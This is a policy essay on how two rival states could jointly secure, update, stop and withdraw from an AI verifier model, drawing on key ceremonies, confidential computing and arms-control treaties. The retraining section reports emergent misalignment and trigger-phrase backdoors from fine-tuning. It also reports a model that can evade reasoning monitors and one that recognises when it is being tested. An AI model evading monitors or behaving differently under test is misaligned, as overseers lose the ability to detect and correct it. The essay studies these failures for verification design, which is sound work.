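Joint training may require each state to hold a copy of the weights. In the procedure described earlier, each state checks the other by repeating the whole training run on its own machines, and so ends up with the weights. To keep the weights from both states, they would have to repeat the run inside the shared data centre and release only hashes. Each would then check the training on machines that the other had helped to install. The states therefore have to choose between a stronger check on the training and a verifier that neither can rehearse against.

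A neutral custodian avoids this only if it also controls the training. Even then, if one of its employees sold B a copy of the weights, A might never find out.

### What matching hashes prove

A and B can check that their copies are identical by comparing hashes. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Even if B prepared two different files itself, planning to swap one for the other later, it would need about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts to find a pair with the same hash.

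Both states already know the approved hash, so B could report it without having the file. A should send B a new random number. B puts the number in front of its file, hashes the two together and returns the result. A does the same calculation with its own copy and compares the results. B can give the right answer only if it has the complete file. The test also works on encrypted copies, so the states can compare files that neither can read.

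The audit environment has to check the weights again as it loads them, because a correct answer doesn't show that B's machine runs the file it has just hashed.

### Splitting a key between rivals

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key, a number of perhaps 256 bits, can restore them. A and B can then store the scrambled file in several places and guard only the key. With threshold custody, they split the key among several holders, and a set number of them must act together to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. Its simplest form works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

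Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13, so 15 becomes 2. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and uses the line

*y* = 7 + 4*x*.

The key is the value of the line at *x* = 0. Each holder gets the value at another point:

- A gets the share at *x* = 1, which is 7 + 4 = 11.
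- B gets the share at *x* = 2, which is 7 + 8 = 15, or 2.
- A third party gets the share at *x* = 3, which is 7 + 12 = 19, or 6.

A and the third party can now recover the key without B. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 3 the line goes from 11 to 6, a change of −5, or 8 modulo 13. The line rises by 8 in two steps, so its slope is 4. Going back one step from A's share gives the key, 11 − 4 = 7.

A can't learn anything about the key from its share alone, because each of the 13 possible keys is consistent with that share for exactly one slope. If the key were 0, a slope of 11 would give A the same share, and if the key were 1, a slope of 10 would. Real systems use the same method but replace 13 with a prime number nearly 80 digits long. The computer that picks the line briefly holds the whole key, so both states would need to inspect it beforehand and watch someone wipe it afterwards.

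The number of holders who must agree is a political choice. If all three must act, each has a veto, and a fire in one vault could make the weights permanently unreadable. If two of three are enough, one rival and the third party can unlock the weights over the other rival's objections. A and B can also unlock them without the third party. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must act, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block the rest, and the key survives the loss of *n* − *k* shares.

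If A and the third party unlocked the weights without B, they still couldn't read the records in B's data centre. But A could use the weights to rehearse for B's inspections of A's data centres, which is a good reason for B to want a veto. A and B would each have a veto if unlocking the weights required both of their shares. Each could split its share among several of its own vaults so that one accident would not destroy the key. Requiring both shares would also prevent either state from using the third party to get round the other's refusal, so this choice makes sense if they fear secret use more than obstruction.

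### The internet's root key

The internet has relied on threshold custody since 2010. When a computer looks up a web address, a chain of digital signatures starting from a single root key can confirm that the answer is genuine. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, manages this key under the name IANA.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) covers all three harms. It calls undetected theft, tampering or unauthorised use "completely unacceptable", and it requires staff to be able to hold a signing ceremony at 30 days' notice. The signing key exists only inside tamper-resistant devices and in encrypted backups, at guarded sites in California and Virginia. Each site has seven crypto officers from outside the organisations that run the root. Three of them must be present to switch a device on and must stay until it is off. Seven more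 people each hold a share of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore that key.

Staff hold a key ceremony about once every three months. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two people who each open one safe, three crypto officers and a system administrator. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, last revised in 2018, adds an outside auditor, a representative of the company that maintains the root zone and two more staff, which brings the minimum to thirteen.

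One safe contains the devices. The other contains the officers' smartcards, in deposit boxes that each open only with both the officer's key and the administrator's. The officers insert their cards one at a time. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which appears in the published policy, so the protection comes from the cards, safes and witnesses. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the outside representatives describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. Before the device signs anything, someone from the root zone's maintainer may read the hash of the request aloud so that everyone can compare it. Engineers from A and B could do the same with the hash of the verifier's weights.

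IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025) requires a video and sound recording, a script signed by those present, a statement from the internal witness and a log of every successful or failed attempt to enter. Staff seal two sets of these records and store them in different places. The public can watch too. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, for example, offers the broadcast and the audit footage from February 2025. IANA (2026) reported that auditors had found no exceptions for the sixteenth time in a row.

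### What has gone wrong at the ceremonies

The known problems with the root key have mostly threatened its use, not its secrecy. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that maintenance staff found a fault in a safe's security mechanism on 11 February 2020, a day before a scheduled ceremony in California. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, which took two days instead of the expected few hours, and the ceremony took place on the evening of 15 February, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

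The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later. Domain Incite reported that without another ceremony, signature checks would have started to fail in July 2020. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, the outside officers couldn't travel, so four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff who stood in for them. The plan was to produce enough signatures for three calendar quarters at once. To keep the internet working, the operator temporarily took over keys that outsiders were supposed to hold. A and B could hardly accept that remedy, so each would need spare key holders already living near the other's data centres.

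According to ICANN, the pandemic also delayed the replacement of the root key, as did a change of hardware. Staff first published the new key in January 2025, and more than 95% of the systems that reported their status had adopted it before the switch on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) says that the switch went as planned, despite reported problems on some systems, and that ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. A and B could change a key much faster, since only a few machines would use it. But a new key would not protect weights that someone had already unlocked and copied.

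The ceremonies are good evidence that threshold custody can work for years among people who want the key to stay safe, but weaker evidence that it would work with a hostile host. The rules let staff force open a deposit box if an officer's key is unavailable, and safes can be drilled open. In B's data centre, B's own employees could do both.

### Why a split key stops helping when the model runs

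The root key stays inside its device, and only signatures come out. A model is much larger, and the chips have to multiply the numbers in a record by its weights, so all 200 gigabytes must be in memory in readable form. Anyone who can read that memory can copy the weights, no matter how many people it took to unlock the file. Cryptographers can use a split key without reassembling it, but the machine still ends up with readable weights.

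Guarded hardware is the simplest option. A and B put ordinary chips in a sealed room and guard it together. The model runs at full speed, and the main cost is staff. One guard post staffed around the clock takes about five full-time employees, or ten if both states staff it. The guards can stop someone from opening the machine, but they can't detect a hidden circuit that was already inside.

Confidential computing encrypts the data in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program and weights it has loaded. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites benchmarks showing a slowdown of less than 7%. However, the users must trust the manufacturer, because anyone with its signing keys could forge the statement. If B is China and the chips come from Intel and Nvidia, B has to trust two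 American companies. Attackers may also learn secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

Encrypted multi-party computation avoids having to trust any single machine. The parties split the weights and the records into shares, as they did with the key, then calculate with the shares. In the earlier example, the shares of 7 were 11, 2 and 6. Splitting the number 3 with the line 3 + 2*x* gives shares of 5, 7 and 9. Each holder adds its two shares, which gives 3, 9 and 2 modulo 13. A and the third party combine the 3 and the 2 as before and get 10, which is 7 + 3, without anyone having seen the 7 or the 3.

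Multiplication is slower because the holders have to exchange messages, and a verifier of this size does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word fragment. Duddu and He collect results from earlier systems. One took about five minutes per fragment with a model of 7 billion weights, and another took about eight. A third, which used a related form of encryption, took about ten minutes to process 128 fragments with a much smaller model. Two other systems sent about 60 and 285 gigabytes of data.

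If each verdict were a single fragment and took five minutes, 5,000 verdicts in a row would take 17 days. The example verifier is also about fourteen times larger than the model in that test, and job records are long. Newer methods may be faster, but they would need to be thousands of times faster to compete with confidential computing. For now, encrypted computation suits small, exact tasks such as adding up chip-hours.

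### A model as the trusted third party

People who distrust each other sometimes ask a neutral person to look at both sides' secrets and announce only the answer. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to an AI model. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores users' private data safely. The model reads the company's code and can output only "YES" or "NO". An AI verifier in B's data centre would do much the same.

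The proposal requires the model to keep no memory between uses, so that it can't carry a secret from one job to the next. Operators could reset it by cutting the power and erasing the memory. But a verifier with no memory of earlier jobs could miss a forbidden training run that B had divided into hundreds of jobs that each look harmless. The audit environment would therefore have to give the verifier related records together.

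The users must also be able to check that the machine is running the agreed model, instructions and limits. Shumailov and colleagues say that, in practice, a full check with current confidential computing requires open weights and open code, but they warn that open weights make attacks easier to rehearse. A and B could avoid publishing the weights by examining them together under guard and then checking only their hash.

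Shumailov and colleagues admit their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether solutions to 1,000 map-colouring puzzles were correct, and it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote code to check them. Today's models are far stronger, but it still makes sense to leave exact checks to ordinary software and use the AI model for questions of judgement.

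The paper also reports that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips did not give data in their own memory the confidentiality that protected processors provide, or ensure that no data remained after a job. Operators therefore had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on. There is also no agreed rule on who should host the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral party, but that would bring back the problems of using a custodian.

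### The September 2026 implementation

Duddu and He built a working version, which they call a trusted model environment. They ran three open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on an H100 and an Intel processor with confidential computing switched on. A fourth model checked each answer for sensitive details and rewrote any answer that contained them. The tasks were answering questions about a private document, finding the items common to several private lists, and searching a private database.

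Protected hardware did not stop the models from revealing secrets in their answers. In the document task, hostile questions drew out sensitive details from two of the models every time and from the third more than half the time. After Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added the checking model, the leak rate fell to 5% or less in every test.

The protections lowered the models' general accuracy by a few points, at most 5.3. One model's score for comparing lists also fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An answer about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, the check added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds. The signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time. Hashing the weights at startup took about a minute. At the same rate, hashing 100 billion weights would take about 12 minutes.

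The system also hides the length of each answer by always generating the same number of fragments. A verifier would similarly need to hide how long it spends on each record. If it spent longer on suspicious ones, B could time it and learn which disguises had nearly failed.

A 5% leak rate would be far too high for a treaty, since 5,000 answers could contain 250 leaks. The true rate may be higher, because Duddu and He counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. But their models mostly wrote free text, and a verifier limited to three possible verdicts could reveal much less. A and B should therefore rely more on restricting the output than on training the model not to leak secrets.

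The experiment shows that checking which model ran takes few resources, but it does not solve the problem of trusting the chips. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts Intel and Nvidia, and they leave out attacks based on a chip's timing or power use. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own cluster, which suggests a way round this problem. If A had a secret verifier, A could run it in B's building on chips that A had made. The chips would encrypt their memory and erase the key if anyone opened the case. A jointly trained verifier would need less protection from theft if both states already had the weights.

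## Who approves updates and retraining

Secure storage keeps the verifier as A and B approved it, but they will soon have to change it. If B installs a new type of chip, B's logs will look different, and the audit environment may no longer reproduce a job exactly because the chip may round numbers differently. Engineers will invent training methods that leave new kinds of traces, and testers will find faults in the verifier. The governments may also change the rules. Cankaya wants the captured evidence to be detailed enough that the states could check compliance with new rules by changing only the software.

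Each change produces a new file that the states have not approved, so they have to decide again whether to trust the verifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. For a verifier, the first assumption would be that nobody has changed the weights.

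### Why a small retraining needs a full test

Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that it would be a mistake for A and B to test only what an update was meant to change. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In another version of the experiment, the code had flaws only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model's other bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so tests that left it out would have missed the behaviour.

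Later work found the same effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal signals raised its honesty above the original level, but more than 20% of its answers were still misaligned.

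The damage is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. However, the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped them predict which questions it would later answer badly. A and B might use a similar method to decide where to test hardest.

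A single overall score would not be enough to judge an update. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two fine-tuned models with the same rate of misaligned answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways. It introduces a benchmark that compares a model before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of bad behaviour, with harmless fine-tuning as a control. A and B could likewise retrain a spare copy of the verifier on ordinary records, to separate the effect of the new examples from that of retraining itself.

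Most of this evidence comes from chat models that researchers trained on harmful examples. A verifier that learns from correctly labelled records and can give only three verdicts may be much less vulnerable, but nobody has published a test of one.

Commercial updates can also improve one property and worsen another. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions, but that when testers tell it to, it can evade monitors that read its written reasoning. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, worries that the company's models are becoming harder to monitor, because its safety strategy relies on such monitoring and has no good substitute. A and B should therefore repeat all their tests after every retraining, however small.

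### An update from proposal to release

Suppose A's engineers discover that version 1 of the verifier approves a training run if B splits the run into pieces that look like customer requests. They stage such jobs to produce 10,000 records and want to retrain the verifier on them.

State A first submits a proposal that describes the fault and the change it wants. The drawback is that State B then knows a disguise that works on the version still in use. Until the update is ready, human experts could check the kind of records that can be disguised this way.

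A then discloses the differences between the two versions. For ordinary software, this is a list of changed lines that B can read. For a retrained model, a list of changed weights would be useless, since retraining may shift all 100 billion of them slightly. A instead hands over the new examples and the training code, and B repeats the retraining to confirm that it produces the same file. If each record is 10,000 word fragments long, one pass through the examples takes about 42 chip-hours, compared with 4.2 million for training the verifier from scratch. Neither state could reasonably refuse on the grounds that this takes too much computing time.

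Each state also runs secret tests, as it did after the original training. Both commit to their tests and pass marks before the disclosure, so that neither can invent a test afterwards to fail an unwelcome version. The verifier may still recognise a test. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found its tests of GPT-6 Astra less useful because the model so often recognised them as tests. Mixing staged records with real ones inside the audit environment would make the tests harder to recognise.

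Next, both versions read the same sampled records side by side. Only version 1's verdicts count, and version 2's stay sealed in the audit environment because a second set of verdicts would give A another way to extract secrets. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one record in 10,000, the states need about 30,000 records, which takes 100 days at 300 checks a day. For comparison, *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, reports that the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, typically tests unattended equipment for 90 days, the usual interval between inspectors' visits.

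If version 2 passes, both states sign its hash. Cankaya notes that a very simple computer can check for both signatures, even when the signed program is complex. The states then install the new version in both countries on the same day, so neither faces a stricter verifier than the other. Haddal and colleagues recommend getting the hash and the software by different routes, and keeping printed hashes and offline copies.

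The states may need to return to version 1 if version 2 misbehaves, so they should keep the old file and some of the old chips. But version 1 still has two valid signatures, and B could reload it to exploit its known fault. The audit environment should therefore accept only versions on a current list that both states have signed. They could sign advance permission to return to version 1 and let it expire after, say, 60 days.

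### Emergency repairs

Some faults can't wait several months for a repair. The verifier might crash on certain records or start leaking information, or someone might publish a disguise that gets past it. A and B could agree to review urgent repairs within three days and let each repair expire after 30 days unless it passes the full procedure. This faster route should cover only ordinary software. Retraining needs the long tests because its side effects are hard to predict.

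Often the states wouldn't need to change the weights. If a disguise became public, a few lines of readable code could mark every record with that pattern as "unresolved" and send it to human experts. This would produce extra false alarms, but engineers from both states could check the code in an afternoon and delete it later. The states could limit a leak by releasing one verdict for a whole batch until they found the cause.

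Either state might call a change urgent to avoid scrutiny. Haddal and colleagues warn that changes made after a security review can introduce new risks, and recommend another review before anyone uses the modified equipment. An emergency procedure would shorten that review, so the agreement should require a full one afterwards. It should also limit each state to perhaps three urgent repairs a year. The permanent version of the verifier could then recheck every record the temporary version had judged.

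### How long approval has taken elsewhere

The Open Skies Treaty required members to certify each aircraft and its cameras. Brookings' *The case for open skies* traces the first discussion of digital sensors to 2007. In 2010 members acknowledged that they would soon have to replace film, which was becoming unreliable and expensive. Russia was the first to have a digital camera ready. By 2 June 2014, about seven years after the first discussion, all 34 members had certified it for one type of aircraft, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*.

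Certification resembled the procedure that A and B would need. A state sent every member technical data on its aircraft and sensors, demonstrated how it processed and copied images, let other states examine the equipment, and answered their questions. These steps didn't end the political argument. When Russia asked in 2016 to use digital cameras on a second type of aircraft, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that the cameras would give Russia a significant advantage. State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials said the cameras complied with the treaty and added no new capabilities. Members approved them that year.

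A third aircraft, the Tu-214, was harder to get approved. Russia had received its first two Tu-214s by July 2014 but began certification only in May 2018, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*. Approval had to be unanimous. Reif (2018) reported in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* that on 11 September the United States, alone among the 23 participating countries, refused to sign and gave no reason, though members had already approved the same camera on the two earlier aircraft. The Aviationist's *Analysing U.S. Departure From the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) attributes the refusal to worries that Russia would later add infrared cameras and radar. The United States signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing, so certification took about four months.

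The chemical weapons treaty has been updated more slowly. It lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, notes that the lists stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, despite published claims that Soviet scientists had studied Novichoks, an especially toxic group of nerve agents. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept quiet to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new weapon. A would face the same choice between disclosure and secrecy if its spies discovered one of B's disguises.

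In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. On 25 October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two Novichok families to the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list of chemicals, and the treaty's executive council recommended the change on 14 January 2019. Under Article 15 of the treaty, a recommended change is approved if no member objects within 90 days. Russia objected in April, which sent the decision to the annual conference of all members.

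Russia had also made a rival proposal, which included nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War. In September Russia dropped the part with the least support, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2019), about 19 months after the first proposal. Russia could delay the change but not veto it, because the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. A and B can't settle a dispute by majority vote, but they could make a similar trade, pairing a repair that A wants with one that B wants.

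Even a temporary delay can help a state under suspicion. Costanzi and Koblentz write that states did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the new lists took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. Whatever Russia's reason, B could use the months before an update to dismantle a facility.

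Novichok weapons were illegal even before the change, because the treaty bans using any chemical to poison people. The new lists only required states to declare the chemicals and accept inspections. An AI agreement should likewise ban the forbidden training itself, so that B can't claim a disguised run was legal until the verifier learned to recognise it.

The IAEA's approval procedure is a close match in another way, since its equipment also sits in buildings the inspected state controls. The agency tests prototypes in working nuclear facilities, and independent reviewers from a different member state's support programme than the developer's look for security weaknesses. Haddal and colleagues say that approval often takes several years and doesn't keep pace with industry. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014) reports that new surveillance cameras took more than five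 years to develop, and that the agency then expected to need another four or five to replace over 1,200 old ones. An earlier American survey, *Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA*, found that successful field tests involving all interested parties were among the most effective ways to bring equipment into routine use.

AI companies replace their models far faster. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited group of organisations received it first and paying users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). If AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a 19-month procedure could leave the verifier three generations behind. Four months looks achievable for a routine retraining. Experts took that long over the Tu-214,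 but they were checking a camera they already knew.

### When one state refuses

Suppose B is hiding a training run that version 1 passes. A, unaware of this, proposes version 2 for other reasons. B repeats the retraining, tries version 2 on its own records and finds that it would flag them. Rather than admit this, B will complain about false alarms or biased examples and ask for more tests. B doesn't have to win the argument, because a run on 20,000 chips might need only three months and could finish during a six-month review.

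If B still refuses at the end of the review, the outcome depends on the agreement's default rule. The simplest default is to keep using the old version, which here favours B because B's disguise keeps working. But if version 1 had wrongly flagged one of B's legitimate ways of serving customers, A could block the repair and keep B under suspicion. This default therefore favours whichever state benefits from the verifier's present faults. It's probably the easiest rule to negotiate, since neither state gives up its veto.

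Something similar has happened in export controls. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, decide by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's control lists. The United States and several other members have responded by adding new items to their national lists. A could do something comparable only if it had its own verifier.

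A second default is that the verifier lapses, so its verdicts stop counting until the states agree on a new version. This puts pressure on a state that values inspections to agree, but a cheating B could escape the verifier by refusing one update. If an honest B relied on inspections of A, A could also demand concessions in exchange for approving an update.

A narrower lapse would work better. If B installed new chips and then blocked the update needed to check them, only records from those chips would become unresolved, and human inspectors would have to examine them. B would then bear much of the burden of its own refusal. This wouldn't help with a newly discovered disguise used on old chips, unless the agreement also treated records showing the suspicious pattern as unresolved.

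The third default is to let a third party decide, perhaps a panel of engineers from neutral countries who can see both states' test results. In the example this favours A, because B can no longer protect its disguise by refusing the update. More generally, it favours whichever state has more influence over the panel. B could object that outsiders would be forcing it to run software it hasn't approved next to its secrets. The audit environment reduces that danger by restricting what can leave, whichever version of the software runs inside. The panel could therefore rule on changes to detection, while each state kept a veto over changes to the permitted output.

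A and B could combine the panel with the chemical weapons treaty's rule that silence counts as consent. An update would pass after 90 days unless one state objected in writing, with reasons the panel could test. If B claimed that version 2 raised too many false alarms, the panel could measure the rate on records that both states accepted as honest. B might still delay the update by a few months, but it could no longer block it by saying nothing.

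### Rereading old records

Delay helps B less if version 2 can later read the records that version 1 passed, as Cankaya recommends. B can't rewrite records it has already committed to, so it has to guess what future software will detect. If each later version independently had a 30% chance of recognising B's disguise, the chance that at least one of the next four would recognise it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The real chance would probably be lower, because new versions often keep old blind spots.

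Anti-doping authorities already work this way, keeping athletes' samples for up to ten years so they can test them again with better methods. New tests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes, some of whom lost medals. A secret training run is harder to undo than a medal result. If it gave B a lasting military lead, exposure five years later might come too late to matter, even if it damaged B's reputation.

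The other difficulty is that each new version can reread old records and change their verdicts. Suppose the states keep 5,000 checked records a month for ten years, or 600,000 in all. If version 2 wrongly flags one honest record in a thousand, it will raise about 600 false alarms when it rereads the archive, and the next version may raise different ones. A could publicise the most embarrassing of them during an unrelated dispute. It could also design an update to flag particular old records it wanted to reopen. The 600,000 new verdicts could also carry about 120 kilobytes of B's secrets out of the audit environment.

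Rereading a random sample of 5,000 would cut the false alarms to about five. But if a hidden run lasted three months and left traces in one of every thousand records from that period, the sample would have only about a 12% chance of including even one of those traces. When an update targets a known disguise, the states could instead use ordinary software to find old records that match it and have the new version reread only those. They should judge each record by the rules in force when the job ran, and treat a new flag as a reason for people to look again. They could also agree that a record becomes final after a fixed period. Choosing ten years instead of five would give A more chances to catch a dishonest state, but would make an honest state wait longer for certainty.

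## Who may stop the verifier, suspend it or withdraw

A state can refuse to sign an update it dislikes, but the version already running may also go wrong. B would want to switch off the verifier in its data centre within minutes if the verifier started leaking secrets, but also if it were about to read the records of a forbidden training run. In both cases, A would see only that the verdicts had stopped.

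B could halt a single inspection, suspend the whole system or leave the agreement. Halting an inspection delays the check on one sample of records. Suspending the system stops all checks but formally leaves the limits on training in place, while withdrawal ends both the checks and the limits.

### Stopping a model takes seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping models across its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or send the job's identification number to Control Room to pause the job. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software finds that the job no longer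 has permission and blocks the request.

A verifier would run on far fewer machines, so A and B could probably stop it even faster. Deciding who may give the order is harder, even within one company. In *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter plus*, Olivier (2026) mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. In August the company had set a default that teams should pause a job unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). OpenAI's managers can impose such a rule on their staff, but nobody has that authority over both A and B.

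Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is safe when the danger comes from the model. To protect B, nothing should leave the audit environment if a verifier's controls fail. But if the failure also stopped the recording of B's traffic, B could escape A's monitoring by breaking the controls. A stop should therefore apply only to the AI model that reads the records, while the network taps keep sending out hashes.

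Even a short gap in the recording could hide a lot of training. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, B's 100,000 chips would need about seven hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The larger run in the earlier example, on 20,000 chips for three months, would take all of B's chips 18 days, so B could complete it if the recording stopped six times for three days each.

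### Who should be able to stop it

If either state may stop the verifier, B can do so as soon as it notices a leak. A might also need to stop it, for example if A discovered that B had reloaded a faulty version that was clearing forbidden jobs. But B can also stop the verifier whenever the random draw picks an incriminating record. While the verifier is stopped, B's chance of being caught, on which deterrence depends, falls towards zero.

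Requiring both states to agree to a stop prevents this, but it also lets a state that benefits from a fault prolong it. If the verifier were leaking B's secrets to A, A could delay the stop by repeatedly asking for more proof. The rule is also hard to enforce because B controls the building and its electricity. The agreement can only treat a stop without A's consent as a violation.

A neutral third party could hold the switch instead. Its engineers would have to be on site day and night and know the system well enough to recognise a leak. B might still cut the power before they decided. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a neutral agency the related power to order a pause in a training run if monitoring finds worrying behaviour. The pause would last until the agency judged the run safe. If an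 agency could stop both the verifier and the jobs awaiting the verifier's check, B would have less to gain from a false alarm.

A and B could use different rules for halting one inspection and for suspending the whole system. Either state should probably be able to halt an inspection on its own, since a leak must be stopped immediately and delaying a sample would harm A only slightly. Suspending the whole system would harm A far more, so it should require the consent of both states or of a neutral panel.

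### Making a stop hard to abuse

Each stop could expire after 72 hours unless the panel extended it, and each state could have three stops a year. An end date matters even when both sides want the pause. In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because of the pandemic, and never resumed them. The treaty draft on the book's website sets a similar limit on emergency rule changes, which lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approves them.

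The state that stops an inspection should also record its reasons. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused by another of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. B could follow the same timetable after a stop. If B couldn't describe a leak without revealing the secret, it could show the evidence to the panel inside the audit environment.

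After a stop, both states would preserve the sampled records and a copy of the verifier's memory, and sign the hashes of both. The verifier would read the same sample when the inspection resumed, so B would gain only a delay by stopping the inspection over an unfavorable sample.

If the stop lasted longer, human experts or an older approved version of the verifier could take over some of the checks. Scher and colleagues also note that, with the training methods of 2025, chips joined by slow cables can run existing models but cannot effectively train new ones. B could switch to slow cables during a long stop and keep most of its customers. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but they could do so without reading any secret records.

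A also needs to notice when the system stops reporting. The audit environment could send a signed message of fixed length every day, so that a missing message would be obvious. But outages also happen when no one is cheating. The test-ban network's data links were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, equivalent to about 12 days of outage. B should therefore have a chance to explain a missing message before A treats it as a warning.

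Suppose state A thinks there is a 5% chance that state B is cheating. A expects an honest B to leave a silence unexplained in 2% of months and a cheating B to do so in 30%. One such silence should raise A's estimate to about 44%. That would justify sending human inspectors, but it is far from proof of a violation.

### How much notice treaties require

Most arms-control treaties allow a state to leave at fairly short notice. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests (Hansard, 1963). Later treaties copied this formula. The Non-Proliferation Treaty added that the state must give a written statement of those events and notify the UN Security Council (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004).

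| Treaty | Notice | Who must receive it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | All members | Extraordinary events |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | All members and the UN Security Council | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months | The other state | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| Open Skies (1992) | 6 months | A depositary government and all members | None required |
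| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | 6 months | All members, the treaty's council, its depositary and the UN Security Council | Extraordinary events, with a statement |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | The other state | Extraordinary events, with a statement |

The "extraordinary events" test does little to restrain a determined state, because the state itself decides whether the events qualify. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty is nevertheless conditional. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect, and it went on to build nuclear weapons. According to Ford, it has never been entirely clear whether the other members agree that it fully left.

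During the 90-day notice period, B's 100,000 chips could provide about 216 million chip-hours, enough for five runs of the larger size. If inspections ended on the day B gave notice, B could finish all five while the agreement still prohibited them. The agreement should therefore require full inspections until the exit takes effect, and both states should complete any outstanding checks before then.

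### Inspections can end before the treaty does

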